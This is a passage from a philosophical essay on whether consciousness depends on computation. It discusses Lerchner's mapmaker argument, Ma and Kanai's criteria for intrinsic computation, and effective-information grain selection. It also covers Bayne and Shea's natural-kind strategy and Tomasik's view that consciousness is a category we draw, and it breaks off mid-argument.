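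The comparison with motion only partly helps functionalists. A train passenger can have one speed relative to the track and another relative to her seat, but it makes little sense to say that she has a toothache relative to one mapping and not another. Functionalists need something more like the train's acceleration when it brakes, which at everyday speeds is the same in every steadily moving frame. They have to find features of a system's organisation that stay the same across all acceptable mappings, and explain what makes a mapping acceptable.

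### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

Some of the appeal of Searle's claim comes from the word "intrinsic". In *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, Endicott (1996) complains that Searle uses it in at least three ways. Calling syntax intrinsic to physics can mean that lower-level physical properties determine it, that we can define it in physical terms, or simply that it is real.

Searle is right that the definition of a computation does not mention voltages or neurons. This leaves open whether a system's physical properties determine which computations it implements, and whether it really implements them. The definition of the number three does not mention anything physical either. But if a jar contains three coins, its contents determine that there are three, and there are three whether or not anyone counts them.

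Endicott thinks we should judge a claim about syntax against a system whose parts are disposed to affect one another, not against a single time slice of a wall. He adds that a good interpretation should keep working over time and should make sense of the system's behaviour as rational and suited to its environment. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an animal is reasoning, but a less promising account of what makes something conscious, since a delirious person may feel terrible pain while very little of what she does makes sense.

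A referee suggested to Endicott a further distinction between having the capacity to implement a program and actually implementing it. A wall might have the capacity to implement many programs because its states match their structure. But it implements a program only if the physical store of the program interacts with the rest of the device in the right way, as a desktop computer's memory interacts with its processor. The proposal excludes the wall, but it would also exclude the lamp, which has no stored program. The brain may not have one either, so a defender of cognitivism would not want to require a separate store.

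### The mapmaker

If mappings exist as mathematical objects whether or not anyone thinks of them, it is hard to see what an interpreter adds. Lerchner, who works at Google DeepMind, offers an answer in a March 2026 paper. The paper includes a disclaimer that its conclusions are his own and not necessarily his employer's.

Lerchner starts from the usual definition of implementation by a mapping, and argues that the formal states in it are concepts, which exist only in the nervous system of an organism that has formed them. To form the concept of red, an organism has to experience many red things and filter out their differences. An algorithm can sort pictures into clusters without any experience, but Lerchner thinks such a cluster is only a dense region in a space of numbers. It becomes a concept of redness only if somebody's experience of red anchors it.

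On Lerchner's account, the mapping associates voltages with concepts in the mapmaker's mind. He calls making this mapping "alphabetization". For example, a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 V is a physical change, but it isn't a step in the computation if the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol. He concludes that the steps of the computation depend on the mapmaker's rules and not on the physics of the machine.

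Lerchner therefore reverses the order that he attributes to functionalists, in which physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness. He thinks that physics gives rise to consciousness, conscious organisms form concepts, and people then invent computation by attaching symbols to their concepts. On his account, explaining consciousness by computation would mean explaining it by something that already depends on consciousness.

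The argument depends on treating formal states as concepts. In the lamp's automaton, ON is whatever state one push changes to OFF and another push restores. A switch can have a state that fits these rules even if nobody has ever experienced anything. Lerchner is right that people had to be conscious before they could think of automata. The same is true of the periodic table, but gold had 79 protons long before anyone thought of it.

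His example of the two voltages has a similar weakness. If the next component in the circuit responds the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 V, then the two voltages have the same effect in the machine, whatever anyone calls them. Engineers designed the circuit to respond that way, but once it is built, its response does not depend on how they interpret it.

Lerchner identifies the mapmaker with the whole living organism, not with a little man in the head. The organism's metabolic constraints filter a continuous environment into discrete states without any act of choosing. But if physical constraints can group states in an organism without anyone reading them, he needs to explain why they cannot do so in a machine. He could answer that metabolism has some special connection with experience, but that would be a claim about life, and he could not support it by appealing to the general nature of computation.

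In the LessWrong post *computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, a critic accepts that brains need something like a mapmaker but concludes that this mapmaker is another layer of the brain's own processing. The post also quotes Alex Bogdan, who objects that Lerchner's treatment of concepts "risks deciding the issue by definition". If having a concept requires experience, and computing requires concepts, then a computation cannot explain experience, but functionalists would reject both premises.

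### Lerchner's replies to objections

Lerchner anticipates that functionalists may say consciousness emerges from complicated computations, as wetness emerges from many water molecules. He answers that wetness depends on what the molecules physically do, whereas a computation is a description, and making a description more complicated cannot turn it into the thing described. A computer that simulates photosynthesis produces no glucose. This is a good answer if a computation is only a description. But functionalists use "computation" to mean a pattern in what the parts of a system physically do, so for them a more complicated computation involves more complicated physical activity.

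Another reply is that modern neural networks represent things by continuous vectors, which are long lists of numbers, rather than by discrete symbols. Lerchner points out that the hardware stores each number in a finite format, and so as one of a fixed set of symbols. He adds that switching to analogue chips would not help, since somebody would still have to decide which physical state is the readout. He compares this with a clock, whose gears and springs move without containing any time, and whose hands show three o'clock only to someone who reads them that way. Clocks do tell the time only to people, but the minute hand goes round twelve times for each turn of the hour hand whether or not anyone can read a clock, and functionalists rely on facts of this kind.

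Lerchner also argues that the meaning of a computation has no effects. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, whether or not the computation is taken to represent pain. But a neuron also fires because its voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner can still count pain as a cause of behaviour because he holds that an experience is itself a physical state of the organism. A functionalist could likewise identify pain with physical parts organised in a certain way.

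Lerchner infers that if a robot's chip did produce experiences, it would have to do so because of its material, regardless of which algorithm it ran. This doesn't follow, because loading a different program changes the physical state of the memory and so changes how the parts of the chip affect one another. A brain can be in dreamless sleep at night and in pain the next morning while being made of the same material. Lerchner allows that a nonliving artificial system with the right physical constitution could be conscious, and denies only that its program could make it conscious.

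Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner by arguing that multiple realizability already involves an abstraction. If two physically different machines run the same computation, the computation cannot be identical to either machine, so it must be a type that both belong to. They think a mapmaker has to identify which systems belong to that type. But a system can belong to a type without anyone identifying it as a member, just as a stone can weigh more than a kilogram without anyone weighing it.

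They also describe a chess program whose output controls a strip of coloured lights in an art installation, with each square of the board assigned to one lamp. They conclude that what the program is doing depends entirely on how people use it. That seems right about whether the machine is playing chess or making art. But it gives a functionalist no reason to think that an experience would start or stop when somebody replaced the lights with a chessboard, since the processor would go through the same steps from the same causes.

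### Beethoven or share prices

Lerchner uses his best-known example to argue against Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation. He imagines a device that steps through a series of stable voltages. Depending on how the voltages are decoded, the series is the melody of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, the same melody backwards, stock-market prices, or noise. Since nothing in the voltages determines which decoding is correct, he concludes that the computation is not in the mechanism.

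These readings differ in how much they change. The symphony opens with the notes G, G, G, E flat, which the device could produce as 5, 5, 5 and 3 V. If we instead read 5 V and 3 V as prices of $100 and $98, the prices have the same pattern as the notes. The backward melody begins E flat, G, G, G. To find it in the same four voltages, we would have to count 5 V as E flat at the first step and as G at the next two. No fixed assignment of notes to voltages does this, so we would have to assign notes to moments instead, as Putnam did with the stages of his rock.

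Changing the notes to prices only swaps labels, like exchanging 0 and 1 in a logic gate. The backward reading changes the pattern, but it matches only a single run.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026), who proposed canonical functionalism, make this second point in general terms. They agree with Lerchner that a single series of voltages has no correct reading, and that consciousness cannot depend on how somebody labels the voltages. But they think he confuses interpretation with implementation. Interpretation means assigning labels, such as calling a voltage "1" or a pattern of activity in a network "cat". Implementation concerns how the parts of a system would affect one another from many different starting points, which one run cannot show.

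### Two criteria and three choices

Ma and Kanai propose two criteria that any computational property must meet for consciousness to depend on it. Meeting both criteria is not enough for consciousness.

Their criterion of system-intrinsic instantiation requires a property to stay the same when we rename the system's states and parts without changing how they affect one another. They compare this to a triangle drawn on graph paper, whose angles stay the same when we swap the x-axis and the y-axis. By contrast, only convention determines which side of a coin is heads.

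Their criterion of causal-dynamical organisation requires that several parts of the system constrain one another, and that interventions on those parts reveal this. A strip of two metals that bends when warmed meets the first criterion and responds reliably to interventions. But if we describe it only by how far it bends, it has a single variable and no parts that constrain one another, so it fails the second.

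One of their worked examples is an attractor network of the kind John Hopfield described in 1982, which settles into stable patterns. We can build a tiny one from three lamps that update one at a time. A lamp turns on if the other two are both lit, turns off if both are dark, and stays as it is if they differ. The network has two stable patterns, all lit and all dark. Writing 1 for lit and 0 for dark, we can see what the network does when we interfere with it.

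| Stable pattern | What we force | Pattern after our intervention | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Third lamp dark | 110 | 111 |
| 111 | Second and third lamps dark | 100 | 000 |
| 000 | First lamp lit | 100 | 000 |
| 000 | First and second lamps lit | 110 | 111 |

The network corrects one wrong lamp but not two. This remains true if we renumber the lamps or swap the labels 1 and 0, so the network meets the first criterion. The lamps also push one another towards agreement, and the table shows the effects, so the network meets the second. A film of the lamps would fail the second criterion, because painting over a lamp in one frame would not change the next frame. A lookup table could list the right final pattern for every starting pattern, but it would have no lamps that correct one another along the way.

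Ma and Kanai do not suggest that such a network is conscious. It lacks features that various theories also require, such as a model of itself and information available throughout the system.

To locate the observer's contribution, they separate three choices that people make when they describe a system as computing.

| Choice | Example | What could show that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Calling 5 V "1" or "0" | Nothing |
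| Partition | Describing a brain by single neurons or by populations, and deciding where it ends and which interventions to allow | Interventions that lack the predicted effects |
| Grain | Choosing how finely to distinguish the system's states | A measure calculated from the system's own transitions |

They grant that labels are relative to an observer, but think Lerchner is wrong to treat the other choices as more labelling. He might reply that choosing a set of interventions is choosing an alphabet of permitted disturbances. They answer that, unlike a label, a claim about interventions can be false. For example, someone might predict that darkening one lamp will turn off the whole network, but the lamp comes back on.

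### Does the partition let the observer back in?

Ma and Kanai concede that their argument is conditional. Somebody must choose a boundary, a set of variables and a set of interventions before the system determines anything else. They do not claim that the system determines these choices.

Evidence rules out many partitions, so choosing one is unlike choosing whether to hear a melody or see prices. Suppose we describe the network by its first two lamps and leave out the third. When the first lamp is lit and the second is dark, the first will sometimes go dark at its next update and sometimes stay lit. We have missed a cause, which we can find by switching the third lamp on and off.

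But evidence does not always rule out every partition but one. Shagrir's ambiguous gate can be described as an AND gate with a threshold of 5 V or as an OR gate with a threshold of 2.5 V. Interventions have the effects that each description predicts, so experiments cannot refute either. Bishop and Nasuto make a related point about the proposal, which they credit to Marcin Miłkowski, that natural selection fixes what an evolved mechanism computes. In their view, selection favours mechanisms that help an animal survive, but several incompatible computational descriptions can fit the same useful mechanism.

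The gate has both patterns of response, and it had them before Shagrir described it, so neither description depends on an interpreter. We choose the threshold, but the gate's physical behaviour determines which function it computes under that threshold. Searle's claim that computation needs an interpreter therefore fails if "computation" means causal organisation of this kind. The choice of threshold brings back the observer only if we require a single computation to be the one that matters.

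Ma and Kanai hope that theories of consciousness will help to choose, because different theories predict different brain activity and behaviour. They give the example of theories that differ on whether the back or the front of the cortex matters more, which scientists can test by recording from both or disturbing both. The method works less well for two groupings of the same states in the same cells. Two people could disagree about whether experience follows the 5-volt or the 2.5-volt grouping, yet agree about every voltage, every movement and every word the subject speaks. No experiment on the subject would then favour either view.

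### Letting the maximum decide

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed, has a rule for choosing a grain. The theory identifies consciousness with a system's integrated cause-effect structure, roughly the pattern of the system's causal powers over itself. According to Ma and Kanai, the theory's exclusion postulate selects the single grain at which this structure is at its maximum. Other grains may be useful to scientists, but the theory does not assign experiences to them.

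Ma and Kanai mention another measure that can select a grain, Erik Hoel's effective information. It is easier to calculate, so we can use it to see how a maximum works. We put a system into each of its N states equally often, and ask how much its next state tells us about the one we put it in. Let p(j|i) be the probability that state i leads to state j, and let q(j) be the average of that probability over all the starting states. Then

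effective information = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂[p(j|i)/q(j)].

Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it moves at random to one of those three, and from state 4 it stays in 4. Averaged over the four starting states, each state has a 1/4 probability of coming next. States 1, 2 and 3 each contribute log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and state 4 contributes 2 bits, so the average is about 0.81 bits. If we group 1, 2 and 3 together, we have two states, each of which always leads to itself, and the average is 1 bit. The coarser description has the higher average because it ignores random movements that carry no information.

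Now suppose states 1, 2 and 3 follow one another in a fixed cycle. No two states have the same successor, so the detailed description scores 2 bits while the coarse one still scores 1.

| System | Four separate states | States 1, 2 and 3 grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement among 1, 2 and 3 | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Fixed cycle through 1, 2 and 3 | 2 bits | 1 bit |

We can apply the same measure to Shagrir's gate by setting its inputs to every combination equally often. Its two inputs can each be in one of three voltage ranges, so there are nine combinations. One gives a low output, one gives a high output and seven give a middle output.

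| Description of the gate | Probabilities of the outputs | Effective information |
|---|---|---|
| Three ranges | 1/9 low, 7/9 middle, 1/9 high | 0.99 bits |
| AND | 3/4 for 0, 1/4 for 1 | 0.81 bits |
| OR | 1/4 for 0, 3/4 for 1 | 0.81 bits |

AND and OR score equally, and the operation on three values scores higher than both. Shagrir thought it ad hoc to prefer the most detailed description of such a gate. Choosing the description with the highest score partly avoids this objection, because it is a general rule and does not always favour the more detailed description.

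The scores still depend on how we test the gate. If we draw each input voltage evenly from the whole range between 0 and 10 V, the high range comes up more often because it is wider. AND still scores 0.81 bits, but OR falls to 0.34, so the two no longer tie. The operation on three values rises to 1.12 and, in this case, still scores highest. We also have to choose the measure. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that effective information and integrated cause-effect structure can favor different grains in the same system, and that the choice between them depends on what one takes consciousness to be.

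### When the structure is no longer a computation

If a maximum determines which structure counts, then which structure counts is a physical fact and needs no interpreter. But this creates a problem for computational functionalism. Both of the four-state systems above have the same coarse description, a two-state automaton that stays in whichever group it is in. Under the maximum rule, this automaton counts when the movements inside the larger group are random but not when they are orderly. Whether it counts therefore depends on details the coarse description leaves out. If a theory of consciousness uses such a rule, two systems can run the same computation and differ in experience, so running the computation is not enough to determine experience.

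Suppose a computer simulates the three lamps by storing three bits, while a processor applies the updating rule to each bit in turn. If we look at the bits once per update, they go through all the transitions the lamps would, even after we change some of them. On Chalmers's conditions, the computer therefore implements the network's automaton. But no stored bit acts directly on another. The processor reads two bits, works out the result and writes the third, using circuits that have no counterpart among the lamps. The maximum may lie in those circuits, or in a small part of them, and not at the slower grain at which the bits behave like lamps. A computer can therefore simulate even a very small system exactly without sharing its selected cause-effect structure. According to integrated information theory, it would then not share the system's experience, if the system had any.

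This conclusion is close to what Searle and Lerchner say about simulated brains, but the argument is different. Searle and Lerchner hold that the computer's program exists only for people who interpret it. On integrated information theory, the program's causal pattern can be real and still not be conscious, because there is a stronger pattern elsewhere in the machine. Ma and Kanai draw on the theory's search for intrinsic structure without accepting its other claims. They leave open whether consciousness depends on chemistry or on a coarser kind of organisation that a digital machine could share.

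Supporters of a maximum also have to explain why nothing below it has experiences. They can point out that a person's experience seems definite, since she has one field of vision and not several overlapping ones at different levels of detail. But if a brain contained several minds at different grains, each could have a single field of vision and know nothing of the others. Chalmers would accept that every sufficient computation has its own mind, which keeps the link between computation and consciousness but gives up the assumption that each brain has only one mind. Using a maximum to keep that assumption makes consciousness depend on more than the computation.

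## Does science treat consciousness as a natural kind?

Chemists discovered what counts as gold rather than deciding it. They began with lumps that everyone called gold, found out what those lumps had in common, and used the answer to test doubtful ones. Some philosophers and scientists hope to find the boundary of consciousness in the same way, without choosing a computation or a grain of description in advance. This will work only if consciousness is a natural kind.

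### What holds a kind together

On one account, the members of a natural kind share a hidden inner structure that produces their visible properties. Gold's visible properties, for example, come from the 79 protons in each of its atoms. Species do not fit this account. Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, points out that DNA is a very good guide to whether two animals belong to the same species, but biologists no longer think that having certain DNA is what makes an animal a member. Two tigers belong to the same species because they have common ancestors, and they look alike because each generation inherited its features from the one before.

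The philosopher Richard Boyd developed a broader account that covers such cases. On this account, a kind can be a cluster of properties that occur together more often than by chance because a common mechanism keeps them together. Others add that a shared history can also keep them together. A member may lack some of the properties, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger.

The hidden-structure account would require all conscious states, in any creature, to share some inner property that nothing else has. The cluster account requires less. People who consciously see a red cube can usually describe it, reach for it and remember it later. A single underlying cause would have to make these abilities tend to appear and disappear together, but a conscious person could still lack some of them. For example, a stroke can leave someone conscious but unable to speak.

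In *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, Bayne and Shea adopt the broader account and add that a natural kind can have borderline members. If some process causes the clustering, it may be only partly at work in a given animal. There might then be no definite answer to whether the animal is conscious, but this would not make the answer depend on an observer.

### From jaundice to a virus

Bayne and Shea take the history of hepatitis as their model. Doctors once diagnosed it from signs such as jaundice and fever. They noticed that one variety spread in outbreaks, while another took longer to develop and had no obvious chain of transmission. Researchers later connected the second variety with blood transfusions, and eventually found that different viruses caused the two varieties. Doctors can now test for a virus directly and use the result to correct a diagnosis based on symptoms.

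| Step | Hepatitis | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Start from agreed cases | Patients with jaundice and fever | Awake adults who can say what they see |
| Collect further signs | Incubation time, route of infection | Kinds of learning, brain responses |
| See which signs go together | Two patterns of disease | Signs that appear and disappear together |
| Infer a common cause | Viruses | Some process that nobody has yet identified |
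| Judge disputed cases | Test patients who have no clear symptoms | Look for the process in infants, brain-injured patients, animals and machines |

Bayne and Shea think that looking for a natural kind avoids the problems with two other ways of choosing measures of consciousness. One is to accept any measure that matches what people report, but newborns cannot report anything, and a measure chosen because it agrees with reports could never show that a report was wrong. The other is to rely on a theory of consciousness, but no theory has wide support, and scientists need measures of consciousness to test the theories. Bayne and Shea regard looking for natural kinds as the standard method in other sciences and find it puzzling that consciousness researchers have paid it so little attention.

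### A tone and a puff of air

One of the signs Shea proposes comes from experiments on blinking, including one that Robert Clark and Larry Squire published in 1998. If a tone regularly comes before a puff of air to the eye, people start to blink at the tone. In delay conditioning, the puff comes while the tone is still playing. In trace conditioning, a short silence separates the tone from the puff. Clark and Squire tested healthy volunteers and people with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form new memories of events. They then used a questionnaire to find out who had noticed that the tone predicted the puff.

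| Participants | Puff during the tone | Puff after a silence |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who noticed the pattern | Learned to blink | Learned to blink |
| Volunteers who did not notice it | Learned to blink | Did not learn |
| People with amnesia | Learned to blink | Did not learn |

Trace conditioning, unlike delay conditioning, therefore correlates with what people can report. This makes it a candidate sign of consciousness, and a useful one because researchers can test it in animals that can learn to blink but can't answer questions.

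Volunteers who missed the pattern were still conscious, since they heard the tone and felt the puff, but they lacked conscious knowledge of how the two were related. The people with amnesia were also conscious. Failure is therefore poor evidence that an animal has no experiences, although success might be evidence that it has them.

Shea therefore wants many signs of consciousness. In another task, experimenters briefly show a word such as "frigid", followed by the letters "fri", and ask for any other word that starts that way. People who consciously saw the word can answer "fright", but those who did not tend to answer "frigid", because the word still influences them. Other candidate signs include using new combinations of visual features, rhythmic firing about 40 times a second, and loops of activity between the thalamus and the cortex. Researchers would then look for the pattern of causes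 that best explains which signs occur together. Shea thinks they might find one underlying kind, two, many or none.

### Can the method separate experience from access?

People can report an experience only if they have cognitive access to it, meaning that its content is available for speech, reasoning and action. Global workspace theorists hold that information becomes conscious only when it enters a system that shares it widely across the brain. Recurrent processing theorists hold that loops of activity within the visual areas are enough for a visual experience, even if the person can't report it. Ned Block called the difficulty of deciding between them a methodological puzzle. If all the agreed cases of consciousness come from reports, it is hard to see how studying them could reveal an experience without access.

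Shea replies that scientists often move beyond the evidence they started with. Biologists first identified genes by the patterns in which parents pass traits to their offspring. This led them to DNA, and they can now identify genes whose inheritance does not follow those patterns. To see why this is not a contradiction, suppose we believed that a thousand brief glimpses of a picture divided up as follows.

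| Access | New test | Conscious | Not conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Positive | 475 | 5 |
| Yes | Negative | 2 | 18 |
| No | Positive | 18 | 2 |
| No | Negative | 5 | 475 |

Access gives the right answer in 954 cases, so it is an excellent guide and a sensible place to start. But in the 40 cases where access and the new test disagree, the new test is right 36 times. We could trust the new test over access in those cases without contradicting ourselves, even though we used access to develop it. We would still need a way to get evidence for such numbers, because nobody can find the numbers in the last two columns by counting directly.

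Shea proposes finding out how many kinds explain the signs. If there is only one, and it is the mechanism of access, that is good evidence that experience and access always occur together. If local loops explain some of the signs and a global workspace explains the others, we might find people who have the loops without the workspace. Shea would count this as some evidence of experience without access. But the philosopher Ian Phillips suggests that the loops could equally be a preconscious stage that produces experience only when the workspace takes up their contents.

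Taylor (2022), in *Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness*, argues that the method could go wrong even earlier, when researchers choose their signs. People who answer "frigid" may have seen the word but lacked the confidence to rule it out, since offering them money makes them more likely to avoid it. The people who failed to notice the connection between tone and puff may also have been partly aware of it, because the experimenters set a high standard for awareness. Taylor claims only that these interpretations are realistic possibilities.

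He combines this with the possibility that consciousness is like jade. Jewellers use that name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but have different chemical structures. Suppose the global workspace and the local loops both produce experience, but researchers have wrongly left all the effects of the loops off their list of signs of consciousness. They trace the signs on the list to the workspace, conclude that only the workspace is conscious and look for more of its effects. The signs they add also come from the workspace, so further work of this kind does not correct the mistake. Researchers could include every doubtful sign from the beginning, but then they might count an unconscious process as conscious.

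Shea's method would probably still detect the loops, since it collects brain activity as well as behaviour. But if people who saw the word without reporting it are in the "not conscious" group, the loops will be active in both groups and will look irrelevant to the difference between them. Taylor has shown only that the method would fail in a case we cannot yet rule out. His objection is strongest against using the method to discover experience without access, and matters less for a patient who has the workspace but cannot move.

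### Too many kinds, or none

Even a perfect list of the signs of consciousness might fit several kinds. An awake adult who can describe a toothache has a human brain, a mammalian brain and a brain that shares information in certain ways. All the agreed cases may have these features, and more than one could support scientific predictions. Using any of them as the criterion for consciousness would include every adult human, but the choice would affect whether an octopus counts. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, calls this the multiple kinds problem. Unlike jade samples, which are divided between different minerals, the agreed cases of consciousness all belong to each of the candidate kinds, so collecting more human cases need not help.

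Chin suggests that scientists stipulate which kind they mean by "consciousness," within limits set by the evidence. He compares this with biology, where researchers use different definitions of "species" for different purposes. One group could choose a kind that includes octopuses, and another could choose a narrower one. Chin argues that neither choice would be arbitrary, because each would pick out a real kind and serve a scientific interest.

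Chin discusses the obvious objection, Chalmers's claim that we cannot define a mouse's experience into or out of existence. The comparison with species is weakest here. Once biologists know which birds interbreed and how they are related, there may be nothing left to discover about whether they are one species. But if two groups of scientists knew everything about an octopus's nervous system and disagreed about whether to classify the animal as conscious, many people would still want to know whether it felt pain. Chin thinks stipulation can be reconciled with what introspection tells us about experience, but the boundary of consciousness would then depend on convention again.

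Irvine, in *Consciousness science*, raises the opposite worry, that the measures do not converge on any kind. In an experiment with pictures that were hard to see, people's ratings of how clearly they saw a picture, their confidence in their answers and their bets on those answers gave different patterns. In brain recordings, some researchers identify consciousness with a signal that peaks about 200 milliseconds after a picture appears, and others with activity around 300 milliseconds. Irvine argues that each group's choice reflects what it already believes about consciousness. When brain measures agree, they often depend on the same reports or recording methods, so they do not provide independent support.

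Irvine contrasts research on consciousness with research on vision. When vision scientists found that brain damage could spare one visual ability and destroy another, they replaced their broad categories with narrower ones, then revised those. Consciousness researchers instead interpret every new separation between abilities as a separation between conscious and unconscious perception. Irvine concludes that "consciousness" is not a viable scientific concept and that researchers should refer to particular abilities, such as detecting a picture or reporting it.

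Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, distinguish the claim that consciousness does not exist from the claim that serious science should stop talking about it. Irvine's evidence supports only the second claim. Toothaches could exist without being a scientifically useful category, just as weeds do.

Defenders of the natural kind strategy can also question how deeply the measures disagree. Bayne and Shea think researchers already agree on many signs of consciousness, and that groups with different starting points could move towards the same kind as they added more signs. Some disagreement has ordinary explanations. For example, a cautious person may refuse to bet on a picture she saw perfectly well. If correcting for such habits brought the measures closer together, that would be evidence of a common cause.

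### Learning from thermometers

The early history of measuring temperature shows how measures can improve without a perfect standard. Nobody could check the first thermometer against a better one, or against a good theory of temperature, because neither existed. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2025) draws on Hasok Chang's account of how scientists solved this problem. They began with the sense of touch and noticed that fluids expanded when the fluids felt hotter. They could then use the fluids to correct touch, for instance when lukewarm water felt cold to a hand that had just been in hot water. Different fluids expanded in different patterns, but scientists compared and adjusted the measures until thermometers and theory supported each other.

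The iterative version of the natural kind strategy starts from people's reports of their experience, much as the measurement of temperature started from touch. Researchers could use trace conditioning, or widespread brain activity about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, to check reports they had reason to distrust. They could then apply these measures to other primates, correct them again, and move on to cases less like humans.

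This partly answers Taylor. The experiment with money revealed a possible mistake about who had seen the word, and researchers did not need to know the underlying kind to find it. But they found it by getting people to use the information, which shows that those people had access to it. A similar experiment would not reveal an experience to which someone had no access.

McKilliam, in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, thinks our limited access to consciousness poses serious challenges for both theory testing and this gradual refinement of measures. Schwitzgebel is more hopeful about the long run. He thinks the measures might converge, and that even failure could be informative, as when chemists learned that air was not one substance. But he calls a well-supported theory covering humans, animals and machines "a distant hope", and expects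 disputes about conscious machines to arrive much sooner.

### Computation or the biology that carries it?

A natural kind found in humans could be computational. Bayne and Shea mention three possible reasons why the signs of consciousness occur together: the brain may process information in a characteristic way that could be reproduced in other materials, or the cause may lie in the electrical and chemical behaviour of nerve cells, or in how brains develop and evolve. The cluster account of kinds is compatible with any of these.

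It might even help with Shagrir's gate, which computes AND or OR depending on where we put the threshold. If grouping signals at 2.5 V let us predict memory, learning and report, while grouping them at 5 V let us predict nothing further, we would have a scientific reason to prefer the lower threshold. If both groupings supported predictions, Chin's problem would remain.

Bayne and Shea use the example of nitrogen to distinguish a kind from the conditions in which we happen to find it. People knew nitrogen only as a gas until they understood its structure well enough to see that it becomes liquid when cold. Similarly, if we knew how an information process produced the signs of consciousness, we might see that a certain type of neuron carries out the process in mammals and that other cells could do so in birds or octopuses.

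But chemists can cool nitrogen and watch what happens. In humans, the computation always occurs in living cells. Anaesthesia shows that living neurons are not enough for consciousness, since they survive when it disappears, but it does not show that the computation would be enough without living neurons. To find out, we would have to keep the computation and change the material, as when chips replace neurons in Chalmers's thought experiment. But the person would give the same reports whether or not she still had experiences, so her reports could not settle the question.

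How far this limits the method depends on the case. Bayne and Shea think it unlikely that one mechanism makes infants conscious and a different one later replaces it, so a kind found in adults should be a good guide to infants. It should also help with brain-injured adults, unless the injury has changed how the mechanism works. Octopuses are harder because their nervous systems have a different structure. For machines, they say a kind based on information processing would be relatively straightforward to look for, but a kind that belongs only to living things would leave open whether something else could produce experience. Schwitzgebel objects that even a theory that worked for every animal on Earth would rest on a narrow range of evidence, and that applying it to a computer would be a huge leap.

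### Would the kind be consciousness?

If the signs have a common cause, the difference between systems with and without it would be as objective as the difference between hepatitis A and B. We would still need a reason to think that "conscious" names that difference. Shea proposes that a word we use to make predictions refers to whatever makes those predictions succeed, as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew its chemistry. We expect someone in pain to complain, to remember it and to feel better after codeine. If one underlying kind explains why these expectations are usually right, it is a strong candidate for what we mean by "conscious".

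Peter Carruthers objects that when people talk about conscious experiences they mean the felt qualities themselves, not whatever lies beneath them. Bayne and Shea answer that a felt quality could be a natural kind, even if nobody can tell this by having the experience. Their answer removes an obstacle to identifying felt qualities with a natural kind, but it doesn't show that the identification is correct.

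The gap matters most if several kinds explain our successful predictions about humans. Scientists might discover that an octopus has the local loops but no global workspace. They could then agree about everything in its nervous system and still disagree about whether the octopus feels pain when a crab pinches its arm.

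## If many computations could be conscious, is consciousness only a category we draw?

Two scientists could agree about everything in an octopus's nervous system and still disagree about whether the octopus feels pain. Tomasik thinks they would have nothing left to discover. On his view, "conscious" is a category we draw, like "table", and the scientists disagree only about how to use the word.

People can mean three different things by saying that many computations could be conscious, and only one of them implies that we draw the boundary. Without that distinction, functionalism too seems to lead to the view that consciousness is a category we draw. The argument is that many different computations could be conscious, so nothing in the world singles out the conscious ones, and so we decide which systems count.

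### How far a concept reaches

In an essay for Reducing Suffering, Tomasik pictures each thing that exists as a point in a space whose dimensions are the features things can have. The things we call tables form a cluster in this space. Human minds lie near the centre of another cluster, which we call consciousness, with computers further out and rocks further still. He thinks any boundary we draw around a cluster will be partly arbitrary.

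Tomasik compares "consciousness" with "justice". Once we settle on a definition of justice, we can study how well a society meets it, but people also argue about the definition. Similarly, asking whether insects suffer raises two questions: what happens in an insect's brain, and whether that is similar enough to what happens in ours when we suffer for us to care about it. Tomasik says the second is "up to us".

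He also imagines a program trained on labelled photographs to tell deciduous trees from evergreens. The program might classify a dandelion, but he would be uneasy about relying on its answer because dandelions are so unlike trees. Our agreed examples of conscious and unconscious states come mostly from people, so he thinks we should be just as uneasy about extending the concept to other creatures. But a botanist could find out whether dandelions keep their leaves in winter. An unfamiliar case can have a definite answer if the familiar cases share a feature that we can look for in it.

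Whether people expect to find something in common depends partly on their view of the mind. Chalmers divides physicalists, who think the mind is wholly physical, into several types. Type-B physicalists think we can learn how experience relates to the brain only by observing which experiences accompany which brain processes. Tomasik suggests that they tend to expect a natural kind, because they take consciousness to be a definite thing that each of us discovers by introspection. Type-A physicalists, including Tomasik, think "conscious" is a label for certain physical processes, so they expect different people to apply it differently. He adds that a type-A physicalist could still accept that consciousness was a natural kind if neuroscientists found a division in the brain so clean that nearly everyone agreed to put the label there.

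People who agree that "conscious" is a label can still disagree about what it applies to. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* records a discussion between Tomasik and Luke Muehlhauser, who was investigating which beings deserve moral concern. Both were functionalists, and neither expected a sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems. Tomasik treated the concept of consciousness as a cluster in a space of features. He thought everything fits the concept to some degree, because no point in that space is infinitely far from the cluster's centre. Muehlhauser replied that an electron is not even slightly furniture, and that Tomasik's reasoning led to "pan-everythingism about everything".

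A small disagreement about the cut-off could have enormous consequences. Tomasik points out that the universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ electrons. If each counted for more than 10⁻⁷⁰ as much as a person, together they would outweigh ten billion people. He does not put a number on an electron's moral weight. He dislikes the idea that suffering in fundamental physics could dominate his moral decisions, but learning more about electrons would not let him dismiss it.

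### Is the word too vague for there to be a fact?

Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without relying on a comparison with tables. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The usual definitions of consciousness, such as there being something it is like to be a system, are imprecise.
2. When people ask whether a computer program is conscious, they assume a precise property that it either has or lacks, or has to some extent.
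3. A property exists only if someone who knew everything could sort things by whether, and how far, they have it.
4. Nobody can sort things in this way by an imprecise definition.
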